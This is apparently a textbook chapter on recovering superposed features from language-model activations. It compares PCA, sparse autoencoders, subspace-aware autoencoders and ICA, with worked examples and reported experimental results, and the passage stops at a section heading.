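$$\min_z \|z\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Wz = h.$$

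Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the standard condition for this to return exactly $x$. The matrix $W$ must nearly preserve the length of every vector with at most $2q$ nonzero entries:

$$(1 - \delta)\|x\|^2 \le \|Wx\|^2 \le (1 + \delta)\|x\|^2, \qquad \delta < 1/\sqrt{2}.$$

The factor of 2 is needed because two different feature vectors with $q$ nonzero entries each must not produce the same activation, and their difference can have $2q$ nonzero entries. A suitably scaled random matrix meets the condition with high probability if $d$ is at least a constant times $q\log(N/q)$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the pentagon, $\delta$ is 0.81 even with $q = 1$, yet the minimisation still recovers any single active feature.

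The number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of $N$, so a modest space can hold a huge number of features. With ten active features out of a million, $q\log(N/q)$ is about 115. (The theorem multiplies this by a constant, so it is only a guide to scale.)

Linear readouts need more dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives bounds on the number of dimensions needed for a linear probe to read every feature to within a fixed error, for every combination of $q$ active features. About $q^2\log N$ dimensions are sufficient, and no design works with much fewer than $q^2$. In the same example, $q^2\log N$ is about 1,400. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe doesn't reduce the requirement much. The ReLU toy model needs fewer dimensions because it only has to work well on average and can fail on some combinations.

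This guarantee for linear probes is consistent with the $N - d$ bound. If each of a million probes is wrong by 0.1, their squared errors add up to 10,000, far more than the total squared strength of ten active features. Each probe is still accurate enough to tell whether its feature is strongly active.

The logarithm also overstates how many features can fit if each feature is active on a fixed share $p$ of tokens, because adding features then increases the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to $d$. With $p = 0.001$, their formula allows about 145 features per dimension, again ignoring constants.

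Exact recovery requires exactly sparse feature strengths and no noise. It also requires solving an optimisation problem for every activation, whereas a network layer applies a linear map and a simple nonlinearity. Cowsik and colleagues prove that a readout like such a layer leaves some error even with the best weights. The readout usually identifies the active features correctly, and most of the error is in their estimated strengths.

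The most serious condition for interpretability is that we must already know $W$. We have only a language model's activations, so we have to estimate the directions and the strengths together, which is called dictionary learning. Levine notes that the directions are identifiable, apart from their order and scale, if the strengths are exactly sparse and the sets of active features vary enough. Features in text often occur together, which violates the second assumption.

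### Ambiguous axes, crowding and truncation

Three problems can make PCA fail here, and each has a different remedy. First, the covariance matrix may not identify the feature directions, even without superposition, as in the earlier two-feature example. The remedy is to use more information than the covariance. If the pentagon's features are rare, a plot of the activations shows five spokes, and rotating the pentagon rotates the spokes. A method that looks for sparse scores can find the spokes.

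Crowding is a separate problem. When there are more than $d$ features in $d$ dimensions, a linear readout can't recover them all, even if we know every direction exactly. We need a nonlinear readout, such as a threshold or a sparse optimisation. Choosing better orthogonal axes doesn't help, because there can be only $d$ of them.

Truncation destroys information. On the first axis of the pentagon alone, features 2 and 5 both score 0.309, and features 3 and 4 both score −0.809, so no decoder can tell apart the two features in either pair. The only remedy is to keep more components. In a language model, the discarded components may contain rare features, which have low variance.

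Full-rank PCA only changes coordinates, so it loses no information. If $V$ holds all $d$ components, the scores for a centred activation $h$ are $V^\top h$, and multiplying them by $V$ recovers $h$ exactly. Any decoder that works on the original activations can therefore work on the full set of scores, and a sparse method can start from them too. It is a mistake, however, to drop components or to assume that each one is a feature.

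We can't tell from the singular value spectrum whether features are in superposition. A matrix of $d$-dimensional activations has at most $d$ nonzero singular values, so counting them can't show that there are more than $d$ features. We would expect many superposed features to produce a nearly flat spectrum in the residual stream, but $d$ orthogonal features of similar variance would produce one too.

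### When a linear subspace still works

A linear subspace can work well if only a few features vary in the chosen data. The network may store a million features, but if only 20 vary across a set of prompts and their directions are linearly independent, the centred activations lie in a 20-dimensional subspace. If we know the directions, a linear readout can then separate all 20 features without error. This is another reason to use contrasting prompts, although the resulting description may fail on other text, where more features are active.

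Networks may make PCA more useful by giving nearly orthogonal directions to features that occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with 10 dimensions on two sets of 10 features, where the features in each set always switched on and off together. The 20 features were in superposition, but the 10 directions within each set were nearly orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues suggest that if real networks do the same, researchers could confidently use PCA on suitably narrow data.

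Even when features are orthogonal, PCA can fail to find them individually. Suppose one set of ten features switches on and off together while the other set stays inactive. The ten features have equal variances and equal positive correlations, so the first principal component is their sum. It explains about 78% of the variance when the set is rarely active. The other nine components have equal variances, so their axes are ambiguous. PCA would find the right ten-dimensional space but none of the individual features. Elhage and colleagues also warn that local descriptions aren't enough for safety claims, which have to hold on all inputs.

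PCA also approximately finds the feature directions if the active features are uncorrelated and nearly orthogonal, with clearly different variances. Interference is then small, so the dot product of an activation with each direction estimates that feature's strength well.

A subspace is also a natural description when a family of features spans it, as when the weekdays form a circle, or five features form a pentagon, in a plane within a larger activation space. If the activations vary much more within that plane than in other directions, PCA with $k = 2$ finds it, and a researcher can study or patch the plane as a whole.

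Sometimes a network stores a principal component. Elhage and colleagues trained toy models with three pairs of features in two dimensions, where the two features of a pair were always active together but with unrelated strengths. When the features were rare, the model stored all six separately. When they were active more than about a quarter of the time, the model stored only the sum of each pair, as a single direction, and discarded the difference. If PCA finds the sum in this case, it describes the activations accurately, because they no longer contain the separate features.

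### Whether large models use superposition

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes that toy models prove superposition is possible, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to generalise to real networks but were much less confident that the geometric shapes would.

Their argument from neurons is that the toy models predict more polysemanticity when features are rarer, and the image classifier InceptionV1 seems to fit this prediction. Its later layers have more polysemantic neurons, and the features in those layers are probably rarer (floppy ears are less common than edges). But polysemantic neurons alone are weak evidence for superposition because, as Shi and colleagues point out, orthogonal features also produce them if their directions don't line up with the neurons' axes.

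Another argument for superposition is that language models store information about an enormous number of things, including obscure people, and probably about more people than they have neurons. This is persuasive if each person has a separate feature, but a model could also represent people by combining shared features, such as profession and nationality, which would require fewer directions.

The most direct evidence comes from SAEs. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites the millions of interpretable features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model with far fewer dimensions, as direct empirical evidence for superposition. The count alone is weak evidence, because researchers choose the dictionary's size before training. It matters more that many of these features are easier to interpret than neurons and that some affect the model's behaviour when researchers change them.

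A high score on standard evaluations doesn't show that an SAE has found the directions the network uses. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions stayed close to their random starting points did almost as well as fully trained ones on several of these evaluations.

The geometry of SAE dictionaries doesn't clearly match the hypothesis either. In *Superposition Without Interference*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) studied an SAE with 65,536 atoms in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. The Welch bound, which is the smallest possible overlap for that many directions, is a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.02 here. They found that the atoms did not move towards orthogonality unless training penalised their overlap. After the model was fine-tuned to work with the SAE, the penalty made no significant difference to accuracy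 on school maths problems. Nearly orthogonal directions therefore seem workable, at least on that task. But the experiment modified the model, and SAE atoms may not be its real features, so it doesn't show how features are arranged in the original network.

Evidence that networks can also compute with superposed features is more limited. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, and with sparse inputs it used superposition to handle more features than it had neurons. A later toy model seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced that model's advantage to a linear mixture of the inputs that its design had accidentally added to the training targets. Without the mixture, the model did no better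 on sparse inputs than one that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. The original model's neuron weights lay mostly in the space spanned by the mixing matrix's top 50 singular directions, so its apparent superposition was largely a low-rank approximation.

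## Sparse autoencoders and dictionaries made of subspaces

Recovering superposed features requires a nonlinear readout and the feature directions. For a language model we start with neither, so a sparse autoencoder learns both from the activations. Unlike PCA, it may not find the best dictionary, and training it with a new random seed produces a partly different set of atoms.

### From PCA to a sparse autoencoder

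Three changes turn PCA, with its $k$ orthogonal directions and linear scores, into an SAE.

We first replace the $k$ directions with $m$ atoms, where $m$ is larger than $d$. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. An overcomplete dictionary can rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways, so we also require the scores to be nonnegative and mostly zero. Finally, the encoder needs a nonlinearity, because scores that depend linearly on the activation can't separate more than $d$ features. The result is

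$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(E^\top(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + s_1 d_1 + \dots + s_m d_m,$$

where $d_j$ is atom $j$, $E$ has one column per latent, $b$ plays the role of the mean, and $c$ holds a bias for each latent. A negative bias acts as a threshold. The ReLU readout for the five features in a pentagon, with its bias of −0.309, was an encoder of this form.

Training minimises the average over tokens of

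$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j s_j \|d_j\|_2.$$

*Scaling Monosemanticity* uses this loss. The factor $\|d_j\|_2$ stops training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the scores and lengthening the atoms. Bricken and colleagues give every atom unit length instead.

The penalty also makes scores smaller than the true feature strengths. Suppose a feature of strength $a$ is active alone and a unit atom points exactly along it. The best score $s$ minimises $(a - s)^2 + \lambda s$, so it is $a - \lambda/2$ instead of $a$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 1 gets a score of 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 gets a score of 0.

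TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and fixing L0, the number of active latents:

$$s = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(E^\top(x - b) + c)\big),$$

where TopK keeps the largest scores and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent and penalise the number of active latents instead of the sum of their scores.

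The encoder only approximates the best scores. Finding the sparsest exact combination is NP-hard even when the atoms are known, and the SAE uses only one matrix multiplication and a threshold. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary-learning methods, which search more thoroughly, but chose the SAE partly because it could handle 8 billion activations. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model can't use, since the model's own layers do nothing more elaborate than an SAE encoder.

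### One subspace or a different one for each token

PCA uses one $k$-dimensional subspace for every token, whereas an SAE places each token in the span of the atoms active for that token. With 16,384 atoms and 32 active per token, there are about $10^{99}$ possible sets of active atoms, each spanning a subspace. Because the sets share atoms, the SAE needs only 16,384 directions to describe all these subspaces.

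PCA at rank $k$ and an SAE at L0 $= k$ both describe a token with $k$ numbers, but comparing them this way favours the SAE, because it can copy PCA exactly. Suppose its atoms are $v_1, -v_1, \dots, v_k, -v_k$, where $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the top $k$ principal directions, and its encoder uses the same vectors. For a centred activation, exactly one latent in each pair has a positive score (ignoring exact zeros), so $k$ latents fire and the reconstruction is the same as PCA's. An SAE with at least $2k$ atoms and the best possible weights therefore can't do worse than PCA at equal $k$, even if the activations have no sparse structure.

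The SAE's extra freedom comes from the choice of atoms, and we can measure how much information that choice carries. Naming which 32 of 16,384 latents are active takes

$$\log_2 \binom{16384}{32} \approx 330 \text{ bits}.$$

At 8 bits per score, 330 bits could store another 41 PCA scores, so by this measure, the SAE should be compared to PCA with about 73 components instead of 32. The 330 bits are an upper limit, because some latents fire much more often than others and a good code would use fewer bits to identify the frequent ones. The SAE's dictionary is also much larger. For GPT-2's residual stream, its atoms contain about 12.6 million numbers, compared with about 56,000 for 73 principal components.

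### Training may not find the best dictionary

A linear autoencoder has no local minima worse than the global one, so training can in principle always reach PCA's subspace. SAEs have no similar guarantee. Dead latents are the simplest example of how their training can get stuck, because the reconstruction loss provides no gradient to move these latents to a useful direction. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2% of the latents were dead in a dictionary of one million and 65% in one of 34 million.

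Training can also fail to find a sparse description that is known to exist. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) built each artificial data point by adding two of 16 random directions in eight dimensions. They then multiplied the coordinates by fixed numbers, the largest 100 times the smallest. Rescaling changes the directions, but each point is still a sum of two of them, so the data remain just as sparse. Yet the average cosine between the learned atoms and the true directions was 0.50 when they trained on the rescaled data and 0.84 when they undid the rescaling first.

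Undoing a rescaling does not always help. When Xiao and Wilson generated the features directly in the final coordinates, removing the same scaling factors lowered the cosine from 0.84 to 0.48. The SAE did best in the coordinates where the features were generated, and nobody knows which coordinates those are for a language model.

### Which atoms reappear with another seed

The clearest sign of this freedom is that two SAEs trained on the same activations learn different atoms. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms and 64 active. All runs used the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. For each atom in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. This threshold is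 strict in 768 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04, even though it allows an angle of 46 degrees.

On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of atoms were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of atoms were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

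Other studies define a match differently. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) pairs atoms one to one and also reports a stricter count that requires the encoder directions to match too. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one pairing, the set of matched atoms hardly changed.

Unstable latents matter less to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, and removing the stable latents still did far more damage. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents, such as a latent for words starting with "Tro", and in 11% of those for stable latents.

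The type of SAE also affects stability:

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 penalty gives the most reproducible atoms but the worst reconstruction. Pooling several runs avoids much of this trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues merged near-duplicate atoms from many SAEs, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new SAE starting from those atoms. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable atoms, but the method required training several SAEs first.

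### Reproducible subspaces behind unstable atoms

Principal components with nearly equal eigenvalues are unstable even when their span is stable, and Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of a similar pattern in SAE atoms. The leading singular directions of one run's unstable atoms approximated the unstable atoms of other runs well, though few of those atoms matched individually. A linear classifier trained to tell unstable atoms from the rest in one run worked almost as well in another.

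They tested the explanation on artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had generic directions, and another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 generic directions almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of atoms can cover a crowded plane, and each training run learned a different set.

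In GPT-2, however, the shared subspace is not small. The unstable atoms had an effective rank of 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with 80–81% for the stable atoms. Part of that gap may arise because there are only about a fifth as many unstable atoms as stable ones, and a smaller set of random vectors also has a lower effective rank. The paper acknowledges that basis ambiguity may not explain every unstable atom.

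Stability is still a useful check because it reveals a failure that descriptions of the latents don't. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had very few stable atoms, even though their latents could get high explanation scores.

### Splitting and absorption

An SAE can also spread one feature over many atoms, which the L1 penalty encourages. Suppose a feature occupies a plane containing two perpendicular unit atoms, and an activation of length 1 lies in the plane at 45 degrees to each. Rebuilding it takes a score of 0.71 on each atom, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. A third atom pointing at the activation would rebuild it with a single score of 1, which cuts the penalty by 29% to $\lambda$. The penalty therefore favors adding this atom, even though the first two could already rebuild every point in the plane if scores can be negative.

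Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. If a feature is spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace, the penalty is not too large, and the scores are optimal, then adding any new direction from that subspace to an orthogonal basis lowers the loss. The proof covers only the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but it can still split features if it has too few active latents.

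Suppose activations lie on a circle in a plane, and an SAE can use only one active latent to reconstruct each of them. With $N$ evenly spaced atoms, the relative error is largest halfway between two neighboring atoms, where it is $\sin(\pi/N)$. Keeping the error to at most 10% takes 32 atoms, and keeping it to 5% takes 63. If two latents can be active at once, three atoms 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly.

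More dimensions make the shortage worse. Dalili and Mahdavi show that if a feature fills part of a $p$-dimensional subspace and at most $k < p$ atoms can be active for it, the number of atoms needed for a relative error $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(p-k)/k}.$$

With $k = 1$, halving the error requires at least twice as many atoms for a two-dimensional feature and four times as many for a three-dimensional one, up to a constant factor. Once $k$ reaches the feature's dimension $p$, a basis for its subspace is enough.

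A related problem, called absorption, occurs when one feature always comes with another. The token "snake" starts with S, so its activation might contain two perpendicular unit directions, one for "snake" and one for "starts with S", each at strength 1. Separate atoms for these directions have a total score of 2, while a single atom along their sum has a score of only 1.41 and uses one latent. The SAE may therefore learn a "snake" atom that includes the first letter, and the "starts with S" latent then doesn't activate on "snake". Someone who relied on that latent to find words starting with S would miss some of them for no obvious reason.

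### The error that remains

PCA's reconstruction error is an exact linear function of the activation, because it is the part of the activation in the discarded components. If an SAE had the right atoms and missed only random noise, its error should be much harder to predict. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this on public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used 150,000 activations to fit a linear map from each activation to the SAE's error vector, then tested the map on another 97,000.

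The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. They checked that the map was not mainly undoing the shrinkage of scores. The error's squared length was even easier to predict, and in most layers a linear probe explained 70–95% of its variance.

In the middle layers, adding atoms at the same L0 reduced the linearly predictable part of the error but left the rest roughly constant. This suggests that some of the predictable error comes from features the dictionary has not yet learned. The rest seems to be a different kind of error, since new SAEs trained on it reconstructed it poorly and produced latents that were harder to interpret.

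A weak encoder explains little of the remainder. When Engels and colleagues optimised the scores separately for each activation instead of using the encoder's, the unpredictable error fell only slightly. Both parts of the error raised the model's loss in proportion to their size, so the remainder isn't harmless noise. Larger SAEs tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

### Features that fill a plane

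The circle of weekdays is the standard example of a feature that needs more than one dimension. Dalili and Mahdavi build on a 2024 study in which Engels, Michaud and others found such circles by combining an SAE with PCA. The procedure has three steps:

1. Group atoms that have high cosine similarity to one another or to a chain of neighbours.
2. Rebuild the activations using only the atoms in one group, which removes most other features.
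3. Run PCA on these partial reconstructions and plot the top components.

Chains matter because atoms on opposite sides of a circle point in nearly opposite directions. With seven atoms spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62 and the furthest pairs have −0.90. Linking every pair above 0.5 joins all seven into a ring. PCA then works well because a single family of features accounts for most of the remaining variance.

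SAEs therefore represent the circle, but split it across many latents. Dalili and Mahdavi picked 77 latents in a published SAE for Mistral-7B that responded to the names of months. The 12 most important ones accounted for only 28% of the activity in this set. A researcher could not tell from any single latent that the months form a circle. The model seems to use the circle, since moving an activation around it changed which month the model predicted.

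Splitting a feature into separate atoms can be reasonable when the feature has only a few values. An SAE with one atom for each of the seven weekdays could reconstruct them all, and "Tuesday" is a clear label for a latent. The split loses only the relation between the days. Splitting does more harm to features with a continuous range, such as a person's age, because the boundaries between their atoms are arbitrary.

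A plane is also a simplification for natural prompts. Dalili and Mahdavi ran PCA on GPT-2's activations and needed 14 components to explain 90% of the variance for prompts with words about time, and 33 for prompts about geography.

### Local PCA

We can also fit subspaces directly. Local PCA sorts the activations into clusters and runs a separate PCA in each one. It represents a new activation using the components of its cluster. Like an SAE, local PCA uses different subspaces for different tokens, and each cluster's subspace is as simple to compute as in ordinary PCA.

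Dalili and Mahdavi tried a version of this on GPT-2. They divided 120,000 activations into 256 clusters with k-means and kept 16 components in each. They rebuilt held-out activations from up to 16 of these subspaces at once. The reconstructions explained 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for ordinary PCA with 256 components.

Both methods use at most 256 scores per token, but the local model stores 4,096 directions instead of 256 and needs another 83 bits per token to record which 16 of its 256 clusters are used. The result shows that activations don't all lie close to one 256-dimensional subspace, but it doesn't show that the clusters correspond to features.

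Using several subspaces at once is important when features are in superposition. If any ten of 1,000 features can be active together, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ combinations, which is too many to give each its own cluster and subspace. The subspaces need to represent features rather than whole activations, so that an activation can be written as a sum of components from several subspaces.

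### Autoencoders with groups of atoms

Subspace-aware sparse autoencoders (SASA), the method that Dalili and Mahdavi introduce, learn such a set of subspaces. They divide the dictionary into groups of $r$ atoms and switch each group on or off as a unit. For an activation $x$, the method works as follows:

1. For each group $g$, an encoder $E_g$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns computes $r$ scores, $p_g = E_g^\top x$. The scores can have either sign.
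2. Keep a fixed number of groups, those with the longest score vectors $\|p_g\|_2$. Set the scores of all other groups to zero.
3. Multiply each remaining score by its atom and add up the results, $\hat{x} = \sum_g D_g^\top p_g$, where the rows of $D_g$ are the group's atoms.

Each active group is a small linear autoencoder. It can represent any point in its subspace without a penalty for using several atoms, so there is less reason to add a separate atom for each direction on a circle.

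Features have different dimensions, however, and all groups have the same number of atoms. Training therefore minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_g \|D_g^\top E_g^\top\|_*,$$

where the first term is an average over tokens and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Just as an L1 penalty pushes small scores to zero, this pushes small singular values to zero and leaves the group with fewer dimensions than it has atoms. (In practice, the training also includes a term that revives inactive atoms.)

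The penalty also discourages two groups from sharing a feature. If two groups each represented half of a circle, both would need the plane's two dimensions, so the penalty would count the plane twice. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere uses one group, provided the groups are wide enough, only one group can be active and the penalty is small. They have not extended the proof to several features active at once.

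### A test on 256 known subspaces

To see how the number of active latents affects splitting, Dalili and Mahdavi created 256 features in a 768-dimensional space, each with its own subspace of 1 to 16 dimensions. Every artificial activation combined four features and a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs and SASA with 4,096 atoms each, and left out the nuclear-norm penalty to isolate the effect of grouping.

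With 64 active latents, the TopK SAE used about two atoms per dimension, or 32 for a 16-dimensional feature, as we would expect when scores can't be negative. With 32 active latents, it used an average of 647 atoms for a 16-dimensional feature, but still only eight for a four-dimensional one. For the 16-dimensional features, SASA used an average of 1.2 groups when each group had width 16, and 2.1 when each had width 8.

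The table shows how much of the variance in a feature's own subspace each method explained.

| Method | 1 dimension | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 64 latents | 99.5% | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.6% | 92.6% |
| SASA, 4 groups of 16 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 95.6% |
| TopK, 32 latents | 99.6% | 98.5% | 96.7% | 94.3% | 47.1% |
| SASA, 4 groups of 8 | 91.6% | 96.0% | 97.6% | 84.1% | 83.0% |

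The TopK SAE broke down only on the largest features, and only with the smaller budget. With that budget, it did better than SASA on features of 1, 4 and 12 dimensions. The test also suited SASA unusually well, because SASA's settings matched properties of the data that a researcher working on a language model wouldn't know. SASA kept four groups, and four features were active in each activation. In one setting, the groups were also exactly as wide as the largest features.

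In a separate test with groups of ten atoms, the nuclear-norm penalty reduced the number of singular directions that held 90% of a group's strength from 7.1 to 4.2 for one-dimensional features. For eight-dimensional features, the number hardly changed, from 8.1 to 7.9. The penalty lowers the number where it should, but a group's rank is still a poor estimate of the feature's dimension, because groups for one-dimensional features still need about four directions.

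### Results on language models

On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three kinds of SAE, all with 24,576 atoms and about 120 active scores per token. SASA's atoms were in 4,096 groups of six, and it kept 20 groups per token. Its first-letter absorption was 11.3%, compared with 21.7% for the best SAE. For ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colours, its absorption was 23.9%, compared with 46.4%.

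The second comparison is less fair than the first because it counts a whole SASA group as one unit but each SAE latent separately. SASA's first-letter advantage also depends on the settings. With 60 active scores instead of 120, the BatchTopK SAE had slightly less absorption than SASA. SASA's advantage on concept families held at every sparsity tested.

Groups also kept more information about which member of a family was present. With at most six atoms per family, a classifier identified the member 86.2% of the time from SASA's scores, compared with 68.9% from the best SAE's scores. With up to 24 atoms, the gap narrowed, with accuracies of 94.8% and 86.7%.

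SASA's reconstruction was worse, however. It recovered 98.7% of the model's loss, while the SAEs recovered 99.6–99.7%, so SASA left three to four times as much unrecovered. A likely reason is that SASA's choice of active groups carries less information, even though the two methods have equal numbers of atoms and active scores. Choosing 20 of 4,096 groups carries about 180 bits, whereas choosing 120 of 24,576 latents carries about 1,090. SASA's scores can also be negative, but this adds only one bit per score, or 120 bits in total.

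Interventions on Mistral-7B gave more direct evidence that the groups affect the model's predictions. After a prompt such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on", the model gave weekday names a total probability of 90%. Removing the part of the activation at "Monday" that lay in the weekday group's subspace lowered this to 45%, while removing a random subspace had no effect. In other prompts, adding a vector from the group's subspace raised the probability of a weekday from 5% to as much as 80%. Vectors from the month group, or random ones of the same length, never raised it above 12%.

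Within a group, the atoms are ambiguous in the same way as PCA components. Rotating a group's scores and atoms together does not change the reconstruction, the choice of groups, or the penalty, so the individual atoms have no special meaning. Dalili and Mahdavi found the ring of months by plotting the average score vector for each month within one group, and they acknowledge that interpreting a group still often requires manual inspection.

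## How the methods compare when measured

Given the same amount of information per token, SAEs reconstruct activations better than PCA, and language models describe SAE latents more accurately than they describe principal components. Independent component analysis (ICA), another linear method, detects concepts almost as well as SAEs. The ranking is less settled in tests that intervene on the model, though supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, have generally done best.

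### Reconstruction at a matched budget

The PCA baseline in *SAEBench* keeps every principal component, so its reconstruction is perfect. But it uses about 2,304 scores per token on Gemma-2-2B, while SAEs typically use 20 to 200, so the comparison doesn't show which method reconstructs better with the same number of scores per token.

A fairer comparison gives PCA only as much information as the SAE uses. The TopK SAE that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2, with 64 active latents out of 16,384, explained 89.2% of the variance. Identifying the active latents takes up to 600 bits, enough to store another 75 PCA scores at 8 bits each, so the matching PCA has about 139 components. Dalili and Mahdavi's PCA explained 74.5% of the variance in GPT-2 with 256 components, and their clustered version reached 84.0%. These figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but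 PCA explained much less variance than the SAE even with almost twice the 139 components.

Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make a dictionary more useful. *SAEBench* gives the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per token, which could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each activation its own atom. Its experiments point the same way. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, had slightly worse reconstruction than TopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight measures. (Two of those five measures later turned out to be unreliable.)

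### How ICA chooses its axes

PCA can't separate features along $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ because the covariance matrix doesn't determine their directions. ICA also uses the shape of the distribution of scores. It works in three steps:

1. Centre the activations by subtracting their mean.
2. Whiten them, so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two perpendicular directions are correlated.
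3. Rotate the axes until the scores along them look as non-Gaussian as possible.

Whitening makes the feature directions perpendicular, even if they weren't before. Let the columns of $F$ be the feature directions, and suppose there are as many features as dimensions, with independent strengths $s$ of variance 1. A centred activation is $Fs$, and the covariance matrix is $C = FF^\top$. The whitened activation is

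$$z = C^{-1/2}Fs = Qs, \qquad QQ^\top = C^{-1/2}FF^\top C^{-1/2} = I.$$

$Q$ is therefore a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and finding it is all that remains.

The rotation step works because a sum of independent quantities tends to look more like a bell curve than the quantities themselves. One measure of the difference is excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a score with mean 0 and variance 1, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and large for a score that is usually near zero but occasionally extreme. Suppose both features have a strength of 0 on 99% of tokens and are equally likely to be 10 or −10 on the rest. Each has an excess kurtosis of $0.01 \times 10^4 - 3 = 97$. An axis at an angle $\theta$ to the first feature in the whitened space has an excess kurtosis of

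$$97\,(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta).$$

This is 97 along either feature and falls to 48.5 halfway between them. After whitening, the principal components in this example have the scores $(s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s_1 - s_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so both lie exactly at the halfway point. They are the worst possible axes by this measure, and ICA rotates them to line up with the features.

ICA can't separate two Gaussian features, because every rotation of them looks the same. The sign, order and scale of its components are also arbitrary. ICA assumes that features are independent, and real features often aren't.

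ICA doesn't solve crowding either, since $d$ dimensions still give at most $d$ components with linear scores. If five rare features form a pentagon in a plane, ICA can line up one axis with a feature, but the perpendicular axis is then 18 degrees from the nearest feature.

### Fitting ICA to language models

ICA has a reputation for working poorly on language models. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that this is partly because researchers used standard software that often fails to converge on their activations. They took a million residual-stream activations per layer from GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, and made three changes to FastICA, the usual algorithm:

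- They scaled every activation to unit length before centring, which limits the influence of massive activations.
- They accepted a fit if 95% of the components had settled, and flagged the others as unstable. The standard rule requires every component to settle.
- If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

Scaling and the looser rule together raised the number of accepted GPT-2 layers from 2 to 10 out of 12. Scaling alone raised it to 8, and the looser rule alone to 6.

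But convergence doesn't show that the components are right. With scaling and the strict rule, FastICA converged for nine layers when Liu and Han gave it 1,000 activations, and for eight when they gave it a million. A thousand activations in 768 dimensions are far too few to estimate 768 directions well.

The ICA components had higher excess kurtosis than the atoms of public SAEs, which had higher excess kurtosis than random directions. ICA's high score is unsurprising, because it searches for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative, because SAE training doesn't directly optimize for high kurtosis. It suggests that sparse reconstruction and ICA look for some of the same structure.

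Liu and Han also measured how much text each component needs. They cut text from the start of a passage to find the shortest ending that still put the component among the 15 strongest, with the same sign. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. ICA's highest-kurtosis components therefore disproportionately detect single tokens and short phrases, which are also the easiest to describe.

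ICA's main advantage is that it needs much less training data than an SAE. Liu and Han note that each SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, at least 4,000 times as many activations as one ICA fit uses.

### Describing the components

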